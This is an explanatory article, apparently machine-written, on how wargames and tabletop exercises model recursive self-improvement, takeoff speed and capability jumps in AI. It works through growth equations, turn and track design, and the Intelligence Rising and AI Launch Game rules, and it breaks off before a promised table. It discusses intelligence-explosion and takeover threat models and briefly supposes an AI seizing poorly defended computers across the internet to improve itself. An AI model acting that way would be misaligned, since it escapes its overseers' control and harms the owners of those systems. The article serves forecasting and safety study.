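# Representing recursive self-improvement and sudden capability jumps in AI wargames and tabletop exercises

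## What these exercises are and what they have to represent

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which people play governments, companies or other actors and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. Armed forces and emergency services have long rehearsed crises this way. Many people also call these exercises "wargames", particularly when the players are opponents. In an exercise about advanced AI, one team might play the US government, another the Chinese government, and others the companies that build the strongest systems. Sometimes a player plays the AI systems. The profile *AI Futures Project* describes a forecasting nonprofit of that name whose exercises draw people from academia, technology and public policy.

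Play proceeds in turns, each a cycle of decisions and results representing a stated period in the scenario, such as three months. The facilitator, who runs the exercise, opens the turn by describing the state of the world. The teams confer, bargain with each other and submit their actions. For example, a company might move computing power from its customers to its researchers, or a government might order an inspection. The facilitator then decides what these actions achieved, by judgement or with the help of dice and written rules. Finally, the facilitator announces any changes that no player caused and advances the scenario to the next period.

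In a game about a flood or a border dispute, the facilitator can usually treat technology as fixed, but in an AI exercise the technology improves during play, partly because of what the players do and partly because AI systems help to improve it. The facilitator therefore needs a rule, written or improvised, for how much better AI has become by the start of the next turn. That rule amounts to a theory of AI progress, even if the designer didn't mean to adopt one.

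Forecasters use the format anyway because they have few other methods for this part of the problem. No past event closely resembles the arrival of AI that outperforms people, and much depends on how rivals react to one another, which trend extrapolation leaves out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI development, lists wargames, trend extrapolation and expert feedback among the things that informed it. A game can reveal that a company or a president would plausibly do something the forecaster had never considered, but it cannot confirm the pace of AI progress in the game because the designer sets it.

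### From Good's argument to takeoff

The idea that AI might improve itself at a growing rate goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, opens by quoting his 1965 passage on an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he wrote, and leave human intelligence far behind.

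The argument works well enough for the first successor, but after that it needs premises that Good did not supply. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the process has to repeat, with one system building a second and the second a third. For the gains to accumulate, each system must improve on the last by enough, and soon enough. Good ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and even a brilliant machine may still have to wait for computing power to test its designs. Good's conclusion may be right, but "unquestionably" is too strong. Anyone writing a rule for a game has to decide how large the improvement is and how long it takes, because the argument specifies neither.

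Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Writers differ over how much the term covers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes the automation of the AI company's own research, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even where humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. The broader definition suits an exercise better because it lets players encounter the process while it is weak and they still have decisions to make about it. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the process is strong enough to make AI capabilities rise at a rapidly increasing rate.

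Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Whether it counts as slow or fast depends on which milestones mark its start and end. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human, during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, they calculated, the passage would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same takeoff would be longer if measured from an earlier milestone, such as AI writing most of a company's code.

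### Speed, jumps and leads

Discussions of a "fast takeoff" often conflate how long the takeoff lasts, whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps, and whether one actor pulls far ahead of the rest. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the others, so a game needs a separate answer to each.

Smooth progress can still produce a very large change in capability within a year. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can reliably complete, measured by how long a person would need for them, has been doubling about every four months. On that trend, a system that starts with one-day tasks would handle eight-day tasks a year later. If the doubling took one month instead, the system would handle tasks of 4,096 working days after a year, or about sixteen years of a person's work, even though the rate of doubling stayed constant throughout.

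A capability jump is a gain much larger than the previous trend would produce in the same time, and it can happen during a slow takeoff. For example, reaching superintelligence might take ten years at the present pace. If a new training method produces a year's worth of that progress in a week and the old pace then resumes, the takeoff still lasts about nine years.

Dividing a game into turns blurs this distinction. With six-month turns, players would see the monthly doubling as tasks of one day, then 64 days, then 4,096. This would feel like two jumps, although both were on trend and players could have predicted the second from monthly figures. Real data may fit neither pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence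 of acceleration in three of the four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This looks more like a bend in the trend than a jump, and a game that offers only steady growth and one-off surprises cannot show it.

The same lead in time can mean very different leads in capability. If task length doubles every four months, a company six months ahead of its rival can handle tasks almost three times as long. If it doubles every month, the leader can handle tasks 64 times as long. This mechanism underlies the warning in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But speed alone doesn't produce a single winner, because two companies a fortnight apart stay within a factor of about 1.4 of each other even with monthly doubling. A laggard can also steal the leader's technology.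 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think China could probably steal the training recipe for an advanced system built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

*Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, provides the best-known measure of the length of takeoff. It defines takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows at around 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

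Christiano's yardstick measures economic output and does not directly measure AI capability. AI inside a laboratory could go from human level to far beyond it in six months while factories, hospitals and ministries took ten years to put it to use. Output might then still go through its four-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow even though capability had exploded inside the laboratory. An exercise therefore has to represent the economy as well as AI capability before anyone can tell whether it depicts a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

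### AI research in late 2026

An exercise set in the present now starts with AI already helping to improve AI. Anthropic states that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, with humans still choosing the goals. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's September figure. The most important evidence is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had unusually deep access to the company. It found that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a progress multiplier of 1.7, meaning that AI research moves 1.7 times as fast with AI help as without. Less than three months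 earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November below 4%. All of them now expect that 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

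The 1.7 figure seems solid as evidence of a speed-up, but less solid as a measure of its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the overall speed-up runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what its researchers found most informative. Some academics doubt the larger story. One of them, Giansiracusa, saw no cause for concern in Anthropic's claims about self-improvement, as quoted in Scientific American: "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't." That is a fair response to figures about how much code a machine writes, but a weaker one to METR's figures, which concern how quickly the models themselves improve.

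The gap between those two kinds of figure matters when a designer chooses a starting value. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll, its research staff estimated that their output was about four times what it would have been without AI. METR's multiplier for the pace of progress is two. Research also requires computing power and the right choice of experiments, so faster coding does not speed up research proportionally. A designer who used eight as the progress multiplier would start the game with progress several times too fast.

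Any value the designer picks will also become outdated quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. An exercise written around that forecast in the spring was out of date by November.

### Too few turns for the decisions that matter

A game needs several rounds in which players make a choice, see the result and choose again, but an intelligence explosion may happen too fast to allow this. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models automated research compresses many years of progress into months. In an exercise with six turns of three months each, a one-year takeoff, as in *AI 2027*, lasts four turns, which is playable, but a three-month takeoff lasts only one. The teams would submit their orders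 when AI is roughly as capable as they are, and by their next chance to act it would be far more capable.

Shorter turns only partly solve this problem. Two-week turns divide the same three months into six rounds of play, but a legislature is unlikely to pass a serious law in two weeks, and no one negotiates a treaty or builds a chip factory in that time. Players are mostly limited to actions they prepared earlier or that one person can order immediately, such as halting a training run.

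The choices that people in the field debate are hard to represent with quarterly turns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, including a monthly speed limit on capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes as Anthropic's chief science officer that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and discusses limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Players who see the world once a quarter can do little with a monthly speed limit, and they can't use a pause at a set level if AI passes that level and the next three between turns.

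Designers can easily avoid this problem by slowing the AI down until players have enough rounds to deliberate. But the players then leave believing that they would have this time in reality, when the designer assumed it only to make the game play well.

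## Do equal steps per turn assume a slow takeoff?

The simplest way to slow AI down for the players' sake is to move it the same distance every turn. Picture a game with a track, meaning a numbered scale of AI capability, on which any company that puts its effort into research climbs one level per turn. An obvious objection is that this rule assumes a slow takeoff, whatever the designer had in mind. Written out in full, the objection runs as follows:

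Premise 1: Equal steps on the track stand for equal real gains in capability.

Premise 2: Every turn covers the same stretch of time.

Premise 3: The step does not grow with the level a team has reached.

Premise 4: A small lead does not turn into decisive power.

Conclusion: The game depicts a slow takeoff, in which AI improves steadily and nobody runs away with it.

Even if all four premises hold, equal steps per turn can still produce a fast takeoff. If five levels separate human-level AI from superintelligence and each turn covers three months, a company climbing one level per turn gets there in fifteen months, hardly longer than the takeoff in *AI 2027*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Toby Ord of Oxford University published in August 2026, ends with a similar warning. If AI help simply made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's progress without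 any change in the shape of the curve. The premises support only the claim that progress in the game never speeds up and never produces a runaway winner, so that is the claim to test.

### What a level is worth

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale, as chess ratings show. On the usual Elo scale, which is logarithmic, every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo. As Ord points out, one could equally say that they have improved exponentially, measured by their odds against a fixed opponent, and it is unclear which description is better.

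A track has the same ambiguity. If its levels stand for AI that can do tasks lasting one day, eight days, 64 days and 512 days, a company climbing one level per turn is improving exponentially. If they stand for one day, two days, eight days and 128 days, the marker still moves one space per turn, but each gain is proportionally larger than the last, so the designer has abandoned Premise 1 by changing only the labels.

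Contrary Research did something like this in a simulation with a scripted timeline. In the entry for late 2027, AI systems begin making "a year's progress every week", yet the entry takes up about as much of the script as the entries before and after it. At that rate, three months contain as much progress as thirteen years at the old pace.

The label on the top level of a scale can also mislead. Ord compares task length to the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. That average can rise to infinity while the share of correct answers only rises to 100%. A top level marked "tasks of any length" might therefore describe a system that never fails at routine computer work but still lacks creativity or the ability to keep learning. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues more broadly that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence. If Reed is right, a company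 could reach the end of a research track without its AI surpassing people at everything else.

### Shorter turns and growing steps

*Press Your Luck* gives the rules of the AI Launch Game, in which four to eight players run research organisations whose programs improve other programs. A turn stands for one year, but the rules describe this as arbitrary and let players think of later turns as shorter and shorter, which is enough to drop Premise 2.

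Ord retells an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. On a track with one level per doubling, the marker would still move one level at a time. Equal steps can therefore represent even this takeoff, as long as each step takes half as long as the one before.

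The AI Launch Game also drops Premise 3. To improve a program's power, a player squares it, divides by 100 and rounds up to three significant figures. Starting from 101, power rises to 103, 107, 115, 133, 177, 314, 986, 9,730, 947,000 and then 8.97 billion. The gain per turn grows from two points on the first turn to almost nine billion on the tenth, but a player who saw only the first four turns would expect modest, steady gains.

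The result of a rule like this depends heavily on small details such as rounding and the starting value. Without the rounding, power after ten turns would be about 2.7 million, less than a three-thousandth of the printed figure. The rounding turns a first gain of 1.01 points into 2, and the repeated squaring compounds the difference. If power started at exactly 100, it would never change.

### When a small lead becomes decisive

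In one variant of the AI Launch Game, players roll a die in secret and add the result to 100 to get their starting power. If one player starts at 106, another starts at 101, and both spend every turn on power, they have 276,000 and 986 after seven turns, and 762 million and 9,730 after eight. The 5% lead grows to nearly 80,000 to one without any special rule about leads.

With equal steps, two teams three levels apart stay that far apart as long as both keep climbing. The designer can still drop Premise 4, but doing so requires a separate rule. For example, a team might win outright once its power has been three points above every other team's for a full turn.

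*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Teams often reached "radically transformative AI" simultaneously, so the game ended with several powerful actors rather than one. These ties may show how AI races tend to go, or only how the rules allocate progress, and watching more sessions would not settle which. The paper also reports that the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. That seems a natural response for rivals who are too late to win, and it means that a lead is decisive only if the leader can exploit it before anyone else acts.

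### A move between every level

If the marker moves one level per turn, every player gets a move between one level and the next. In the game, an AI system therefore cannot pass through three levels while a government is still deliberating about the first. This assumption remains even if the designers relabel the levels, shorten the time each turn represents or add a winner-take-all rule.

It is a strong assumption that institutions will be able to act at every capability level. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would have to handle new challenges far faster than its institutions are designed to, without time for long deliberation or trial and error. Shortening the turns to four days would not remove the assumption, since the legislature would still get a move in each one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later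 round of the takeoff debate, explains that in a slow takeoff people can see what is happening before the situation becomes desperate, test systems slightly below human level, and bring governments on board. A game that guarantees a move at every level assumes much of this from the start.

The objection is therefore partly right, but too broad. Equal steps per turn don't specify how AI capability grows, but they do assume that the world can respond at every capability level, which is the part of a slow takeoff that matters most to players.

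### The growth law

A designer who wants progress to speed up has to decide how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Models of recursive self-improvement commonly use the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is some measure of AI capability and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r sets the strength of the feedback, because doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2 to the power r. With k = 0.1 and a starting capability of 1, four values of r give these results:

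| r | Effect on the rate when A doubles | Time for the first doubling | Time for the second doubling | A at time 5 | A at time 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 20 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | rises by 41% | 8.3 | 11.7 | 1.56 | 2.10 |
| 1 | doubles | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1.65 | 2.46 |
| 2 | quadruples | 5 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 10.0 |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Capability still grows without limit, along a straight line if r is 0 and more slowly than that if r is negative. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the previous one, so infinitely many fit into a finite period. Capability then passes every finite level before a certain date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability would literally become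 infinite. The usual view is that the equation stops describing reality before that date.

Several recent models derive r from two opposing effects. Extra research labour speeds up progress, but less than proportionally because researchers duplicate one another's work, and the exponent λ measures how much it helps. Ideas also get harder to find, at a rate set by the exponent β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, and A measures how efficiently it uses that stock, then r = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and the curve has an asymptote, while swapping the two values gives 0.8 and no asymptote. Ord notes that this describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour. The AI could also spend its effort on becoming more intelligent, so he regards the result as something of a lower bound.

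At time 5 in the table, all four curves lie between 1.5 and 2, so they would be hard to tell apart with a noisy measure of capability, even though one is halfway to the time at which it becomes infinite. Measurements from 2026 therefore cannot determine r, and the designer has to choose it and should say so.

### Why generation time matters

Under the growth law, feedback is continuous, so every small gain in capability goes straight back into research. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test an improved system before it can contribute. The generation time is the time from one AI system to the better one it helps build.

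Ord proves that capability cannot reach a vertical asymptote unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes the same time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Capability therefore stays finite at every date, however steeply the gains grow from one generation to the next. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. For example, the law with r = 2 reaches infinity at a finite date in continuous time, but with generations of equal length it produces doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent grows exponentially.

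The generation times also have to shrink quickly enough. If generations last a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. If they last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, even though they too approach zero. The gains only have to add up without limit, so the same gain in every generation is enough.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), uses a reactor example to discuss returns on investment, but the example also shows why timing matters. In Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level took two minutes to double because the chain reaction could grow only with the help of a small fraction of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006,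 the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster, with the same gain per generation.

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is very likely. Some feedback loops in AI, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, take decades. Others, such as improving the main training run, take months. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but that loop probably runs out of improvements if the underlying model stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth would begin at the exponential rate of human research, accelerate while AI shortened the loop, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and then level off.

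Ord's theorem does not justify assuming a slow takeoff, however. In the AI Launch Game, the generation time is fixed at one turn, and power still rises from 986 to 8.97 billion in three turns. The theorem also describes what happens as capability or time goes to infinity, but players see only a finite stretch of the curve. Ord stresses that no one can tell from a finite stretch whether an asymptote lies ahead. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching an asymptote. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would help game designers as well as regulators.

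### How copying an equation slows the takeoff

When the facilitator applies a growth rule once per turn, each gain in capability can't speed up further growth until the next turn. Suppose a designer believes that capability follows dA/dt = 0.1A², starting from A = 1. The exact solution, A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), reaches infinity at time 10. To make this playable, the designer adds 0.1A² to capability at the end of each turn. The table compares the exact solution with this rule and with a version that takes ten smaller steps per turn.

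| Turn | Exact solution | Ten steps per turn | One step per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | infinite | 30 | 6.1 |
| 11 | – | over 10^23 | 9.9 |
| 13 | – | – | 58 |
| 14 | – | – | 398 |

At turn 10, when capability should be infinite, the players see AI about six times as capable as at the start. Its capability reaches 398 at turn 14, but the exact solution passes that level just before turn 10. If each turn is three months, the designer unintentionally gives the players an extra year.

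The delay arises because the rule applies the rate from the start of each turn to the whole turn, even though the rate rises during the turn. For exponential growth the error is small: at 10% per turn, ten turns give growth by a factor of 2.59 instead of 2.72. When r is above 1 the error has no upper limit, so the shortcut is least accurate for designers who want to model an intelligence explosion.

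Smaller steps largely fix the problem. If the facilitator's spreadsheet adds 0.01A² to A ten times per turn, capability passes 398 about halfway between turns 10 and 11. Alternatively, the designer can solve the equation exactly, which gives a capability of A/(1 − 0.1A) at the end of a turn that starts at A. This formula works only while A is below 10. Once A is 10 or more, capability becomes infinite within the coming turn, after a fraction 10/A of the turn has passed. At A = 20, for example, this happens halfway through. The facilitator can stop the clock shortly before that moment and ask for decisions. Either method also needs a ceiling on capability, because the game can't be run with an infinite value.

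Both repairs assume that feedback is nearly continuous. If the designer thinks the research loop takes three months and each turn covers three months, one step per turn is correct and the equation is the rough approximation. A two-week loop needs six or seven steps per turn, and a six-month loop needs one step every second turn. If AI shortens the loop as the game goes on, later turns need more steps than earlier ones. The number of steps per turn implies how long the loop takes, so the designer should choose it deliberately.

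### Yudkowsky and Hanson on hard takeoff

The growth law a designer finds believable depends partly on their view of a dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI could "foom", or improve itself extremely quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about this in 2008.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argues that people have so far improved technology with brains that stayed roughly the same, whereas an AI that rewrote its own thinking would improve its ability to make further improvements. He expected this process either to stall or to accelerate explosively, because a smooth takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also expected sudden gains. An AI that was improving very slowly might seize poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000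 times the computing power made it only ten times better at improving itself, every later improvement would build on that gain. Another jump might come when the AI became able to do AI theory as human researchers do. He doubted that any mathematics could predict a trajectory with so many irregularities.

The growth law supports only part of this. An r of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but a range of values between 0 and 1 gives progress that neither dies out nor explodes. One reader of the post objected that the growth constant can take any value, so no sharp line separates fast from slow. Yudkowsky replied to another reader that only a narrow range of all possible speeds would seem gradual to people. The second reader answered that the process starts near that range because people do the early work. The evidence from 2026 favours the second reader so far, since METR estimated that Anthropic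 was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, which is neither a fizzle nor an explosion. But Yudkowsky expected the full explosion only once AI could do AI theory, and that prediction may be tested soon.

Hanson thought the argument left out too much. He wrote that dozens of factors usually develop together and speed one another up, yet overall growth is exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can model explosive growth by picking two factors that reinforce each other and ignoring diminishing returns. His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Its ideas were excellent, but Hanson thought effective tools also need thousands of small insights from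 a large community.

Hanson still expected economic growth to accelerate sharply, though. Yudkowsky attributes to him, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it, a middle scenario between fizzle and explosion, in which the world economy's doubling time falls to between a month and a year and people have some chance to react. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected a transition lasting roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, followed by an economy that doubles every few months or faster. In a game with three-month turns, the transition would take about forty turns, after which the world economy might double every turn.

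The most useful part of the debate for an exercise designer is a short exchange about time. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument did not need a one-week takeoff, and that two years would do. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. Two years is eight quarterly turns, which is plenty for a game, so they were disagreeing about whether anyone outside the project would know to use those turns. Hanson has since argued, in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), that it is quite rare for one project to keep a powerful technology secret for long. A designer who lets every team see the capability track builds Hanson's answer into the game. If the leading company's level is hidden, the other teams may spend eight turns on something else.

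A fast takeoff might also happen without a feedback loop. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with zero to thirty person-years of research. The essay concedes that this belief is unusual, and contrasts it with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. A designer who shares this belief will gain little from adjusting r, because the whole transition could happen between two turns, before any research multiplier mattered.

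### Tracks with too few levels

A designer can also make the opposite mistake and show jumps where the underlying progress is smooth. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months and each level on the track represents sixteen times the capability of the one below. Reaching the next level then takes sixteen months. With three-month turns, the marker moves only once every five or six turns, and players see a sixteenfold gain arrive at once, even though capability rose by about 68% every turn.

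A coarse track also exaggerates leads. At this pace, a company one month ahead of its rival is about 19% more capable. If the leader reaches the next level just before the turn ends and the rival just misses it, the board shows a sixteenfold gap. The rival may then start a war or steal the leader's model over a difference that would have disappeared from the board by the next turn.

Adding more levels helps, but the designer can also keep the track short and record each company's capability separately as an exact number. The facilitator then carries fractions of a level over from turn to turn. If the rules rounded down instead, a company that earned 0.4 of a level each turn would never advance. Players can still see a simple track, along with an estimate of how close each company is to the next level.

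## Writing the research feedback loop as a rule

A facilitator can track each company's AI capability from turn to turn in a spreadsheet, but if capability follows a fixed curve, the players cannot affect it. In an exercise, a company may move staff from research to products, a government may seize a data centre, and a rival may steal a model. Each of these actions should change how fast AI improves, so the designer needs a rule that connects the players' choices to the growth law.

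### What the research score stands for

Intelligence Rising, the role-playing game about an AI race, measures research capacity in people. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe how each organisation has a limited amount of AI "talent", which it divides every turn between research and products. They wanted players to compete for something scarce, and players' actions can change how much talent each organisation has. The AI Launch Game uses the power of each player's program, so one number represents both how capable the AI is and how much research it can do. *AI 2027* uses the progress multiplier, which measures speed.

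The choice of which inputs to count determines which actions can affect research. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China considers stealing a model that would speed up its research by nearly 50%. The White House draws up a plan to give rival companies' data centres to the leading company, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. A game that counts only researchers has no obvious way to represent either action, so the facilitator would have to guess how many researchers the chips or the stolen model are equivalent to.

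A multiplier isn't enough on its own either, because it compares a company with the same company working without AI. A company with excellent AI but very few chips can have a high multiplier and still fall behind. The simplest solution is to record two numbers for each team: a base pace, which depends on its staff and computing power, and a multiplier, which depends on its AI. The team's actual pace is its base pace times its multiplier. Suppose the leader has a base of 1 and a multiplier of 4, while a rival has a base of 0.4 and a multiplier of 2. The leader's pace is 4 and the rival's is 0.8. If the rival steals the leader's model, its multiplier rises to 4 and its pace doubles to 1.6, but that is still well below the leader's pace, and the rival needs more chips or staff to go any faster.

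### Talent and dice in Intelligence Rising

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a slide deck that introduces players to Intelligence Rising, gives the basic procedure. Every turn, a team must assign all its talent to new technologies or to products. The facilitator resolves actions by rolling six-sided dice, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, a project gets one die for each unit of talent assigned to it. The technologies form a technology tree, a chart in which teams must research earlier technologies to unlock later ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the designers later simplified the tree into two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error.

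If one success is enough for a discovery, a project with one unit of talent has a 33% chance each turn, three units have 70% and six have 91%. Doubling the team from three to six therefore adds much less than the first three units did. This is a reasonable model of a company crowding researchers onto one problem, and the designer needs no extra rule to produce it.

The feedback comes from the rewards for discoveries. In the slides' example, a "General Language Model" gives a team one more unit of talent. A product built on that model adds to the team's budget instead, and an automated propaganda tool adds to the team's soft power (its ability to persuade and attract). Teams can spend their budget on hiring, so products also help research indirectly.

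A fixed bonus like this makes research capacity grow linearly. The table compares two teams that each start with six dice. One gains a die every turn, and the other gains a die for each die that succeeds.

| Turns played | One more die per turn | One more die per successful die (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | 11 | 25 |
| 10 | 16 | 107 |

With the fixed bonus, a discovery adds one die whether the team has six dice or fifty. For a team that starts with six, the first extra die increases capacity by 17% and the fifth by 10%. With the proportional bonus, every success adds a die, so a team expects to gain a third of its current dice each turn and doubles its capacity about every 2.4 turns. In the growth law, r is 0 under the fixed bonus and 1 under the proportional one.

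Even with a fixed bonus, a large team could spread its dice over many projects and collect several bonuses in one turn, which would bring back exponential growth until the tree ran out of technologies. The two lanes probably close most of this loophole. If each lane opens one technology at a time, a team can gain at most two units of talent from basic research per turn.

Intelligence Rising lasts four to six rounds, so the difference between the two rules stays moderate. After six rounds, the fixed bonus gives 12 dice and the proportional one about 34. Its facilitators describe the game as modelling progress that continues "at a similar or accelerated pace", but the talent bonus adds very little acceleration. Any acceleration must come mostly from what the higher technology levels contain and how the facilitator narrates them. That may be fine for a game used mainly for teaching, but it would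 be a poor basis for claims about how recursive self-improvement changes a race.

A designer who adopts the proportional rule should expect luck to matter more. A team with six dice has about a one in eleven chance of rolling no successes on its first turn, in which case it can expect 19 dice after five turns. A team that rolls four successes, which is almost as likely, can expect 32, even though it made no better decisions. Once teams have more than about ten dice, the facilitator can add a third to the pool each turn instead of rolling, which removes most of the luck and the need to count dice. Capacity can only double in a turn, even if every die succeeds, so a designer who wants faster growth has to let a single success add more than one die.

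### Squared power in the AI Launch Game

The AI Launch Game has a much stronger rule. Each turn, a player picks one property of a program (power, safety or, for companies, market appeal), multiplies its value by the power of the program doing the work, divides by 100 and rounds up. For example, a power of 115 raises a market score of 101 to 117. When a program works on its own power, the rule squares that power before dividing by 100, which produces the climb from 101 to 8.97 billion.

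The growth is doubly exponential. Ignoring rounding, power divided by 100 starts at 1.01, and each turn squares it. It is 1.01² after one turn, 1.01⁴ after two, 1.01⁸ after three, and 1.01¹⁰²⁴ after ten.

Because power improves everything else too, the order of players' actions matters a great deal. If a player spends seven turns on power and one on safety, the safety turn raises safety from 101 to 103 if it comes first, but from 101 to 996 if it comes last, when power is 986. Power ends at the same level either way, but waiting gives the player almost ten times the safety. According to the published analysis of the game, academic players have no motive to work on safety until just before power reaches risky levels, at which point a program may launch itself by accident.

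The rule assumes that AI speeds up safety research exactly as much as capability research, and that a team can do the safety work in one turn at the end, so this result is not a finding about real laboratories. If safety research needs long experiments or years of experience with weaker systems, waiting is a bad strategy. A designer can represent this by making power speed up safety research less than capability research, or by capping how much safety a team can gain in one turn.

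Weakening the feedback changes the timing more than the eventual outcome. Suppose a player multiplies power by the square root of power/100 instead of by power/100, again without rounding. After ten turns, power is only about 178, compared with 2.7 million under the original rule. But growth is still doubly exponential, and after twenty turns power exceeds ten quadrillion. The same rule would therefore produce an AI winter in a ten-turn game and an intelligence explosion in a twenty-turn game, so the designer should treat the game's length as part of the rule and calculate power through the last turn before anyone plays.

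### The multipliers behind *AI 2027*

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, is closer to a usable rule than the scenario itself. It applies the multiplier only to improvements in software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI, and holds computing power roughly constant.

They then estimate how long people would need, without AI help, to get from each milestone to the next. The superhuman coder does the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, but much faster and in many copies. The superhuman AI researcher does the same for research as a whole. The superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any human researcher, and the last milestone is superintelligence. The table gives their median estimates and what those imply in months.

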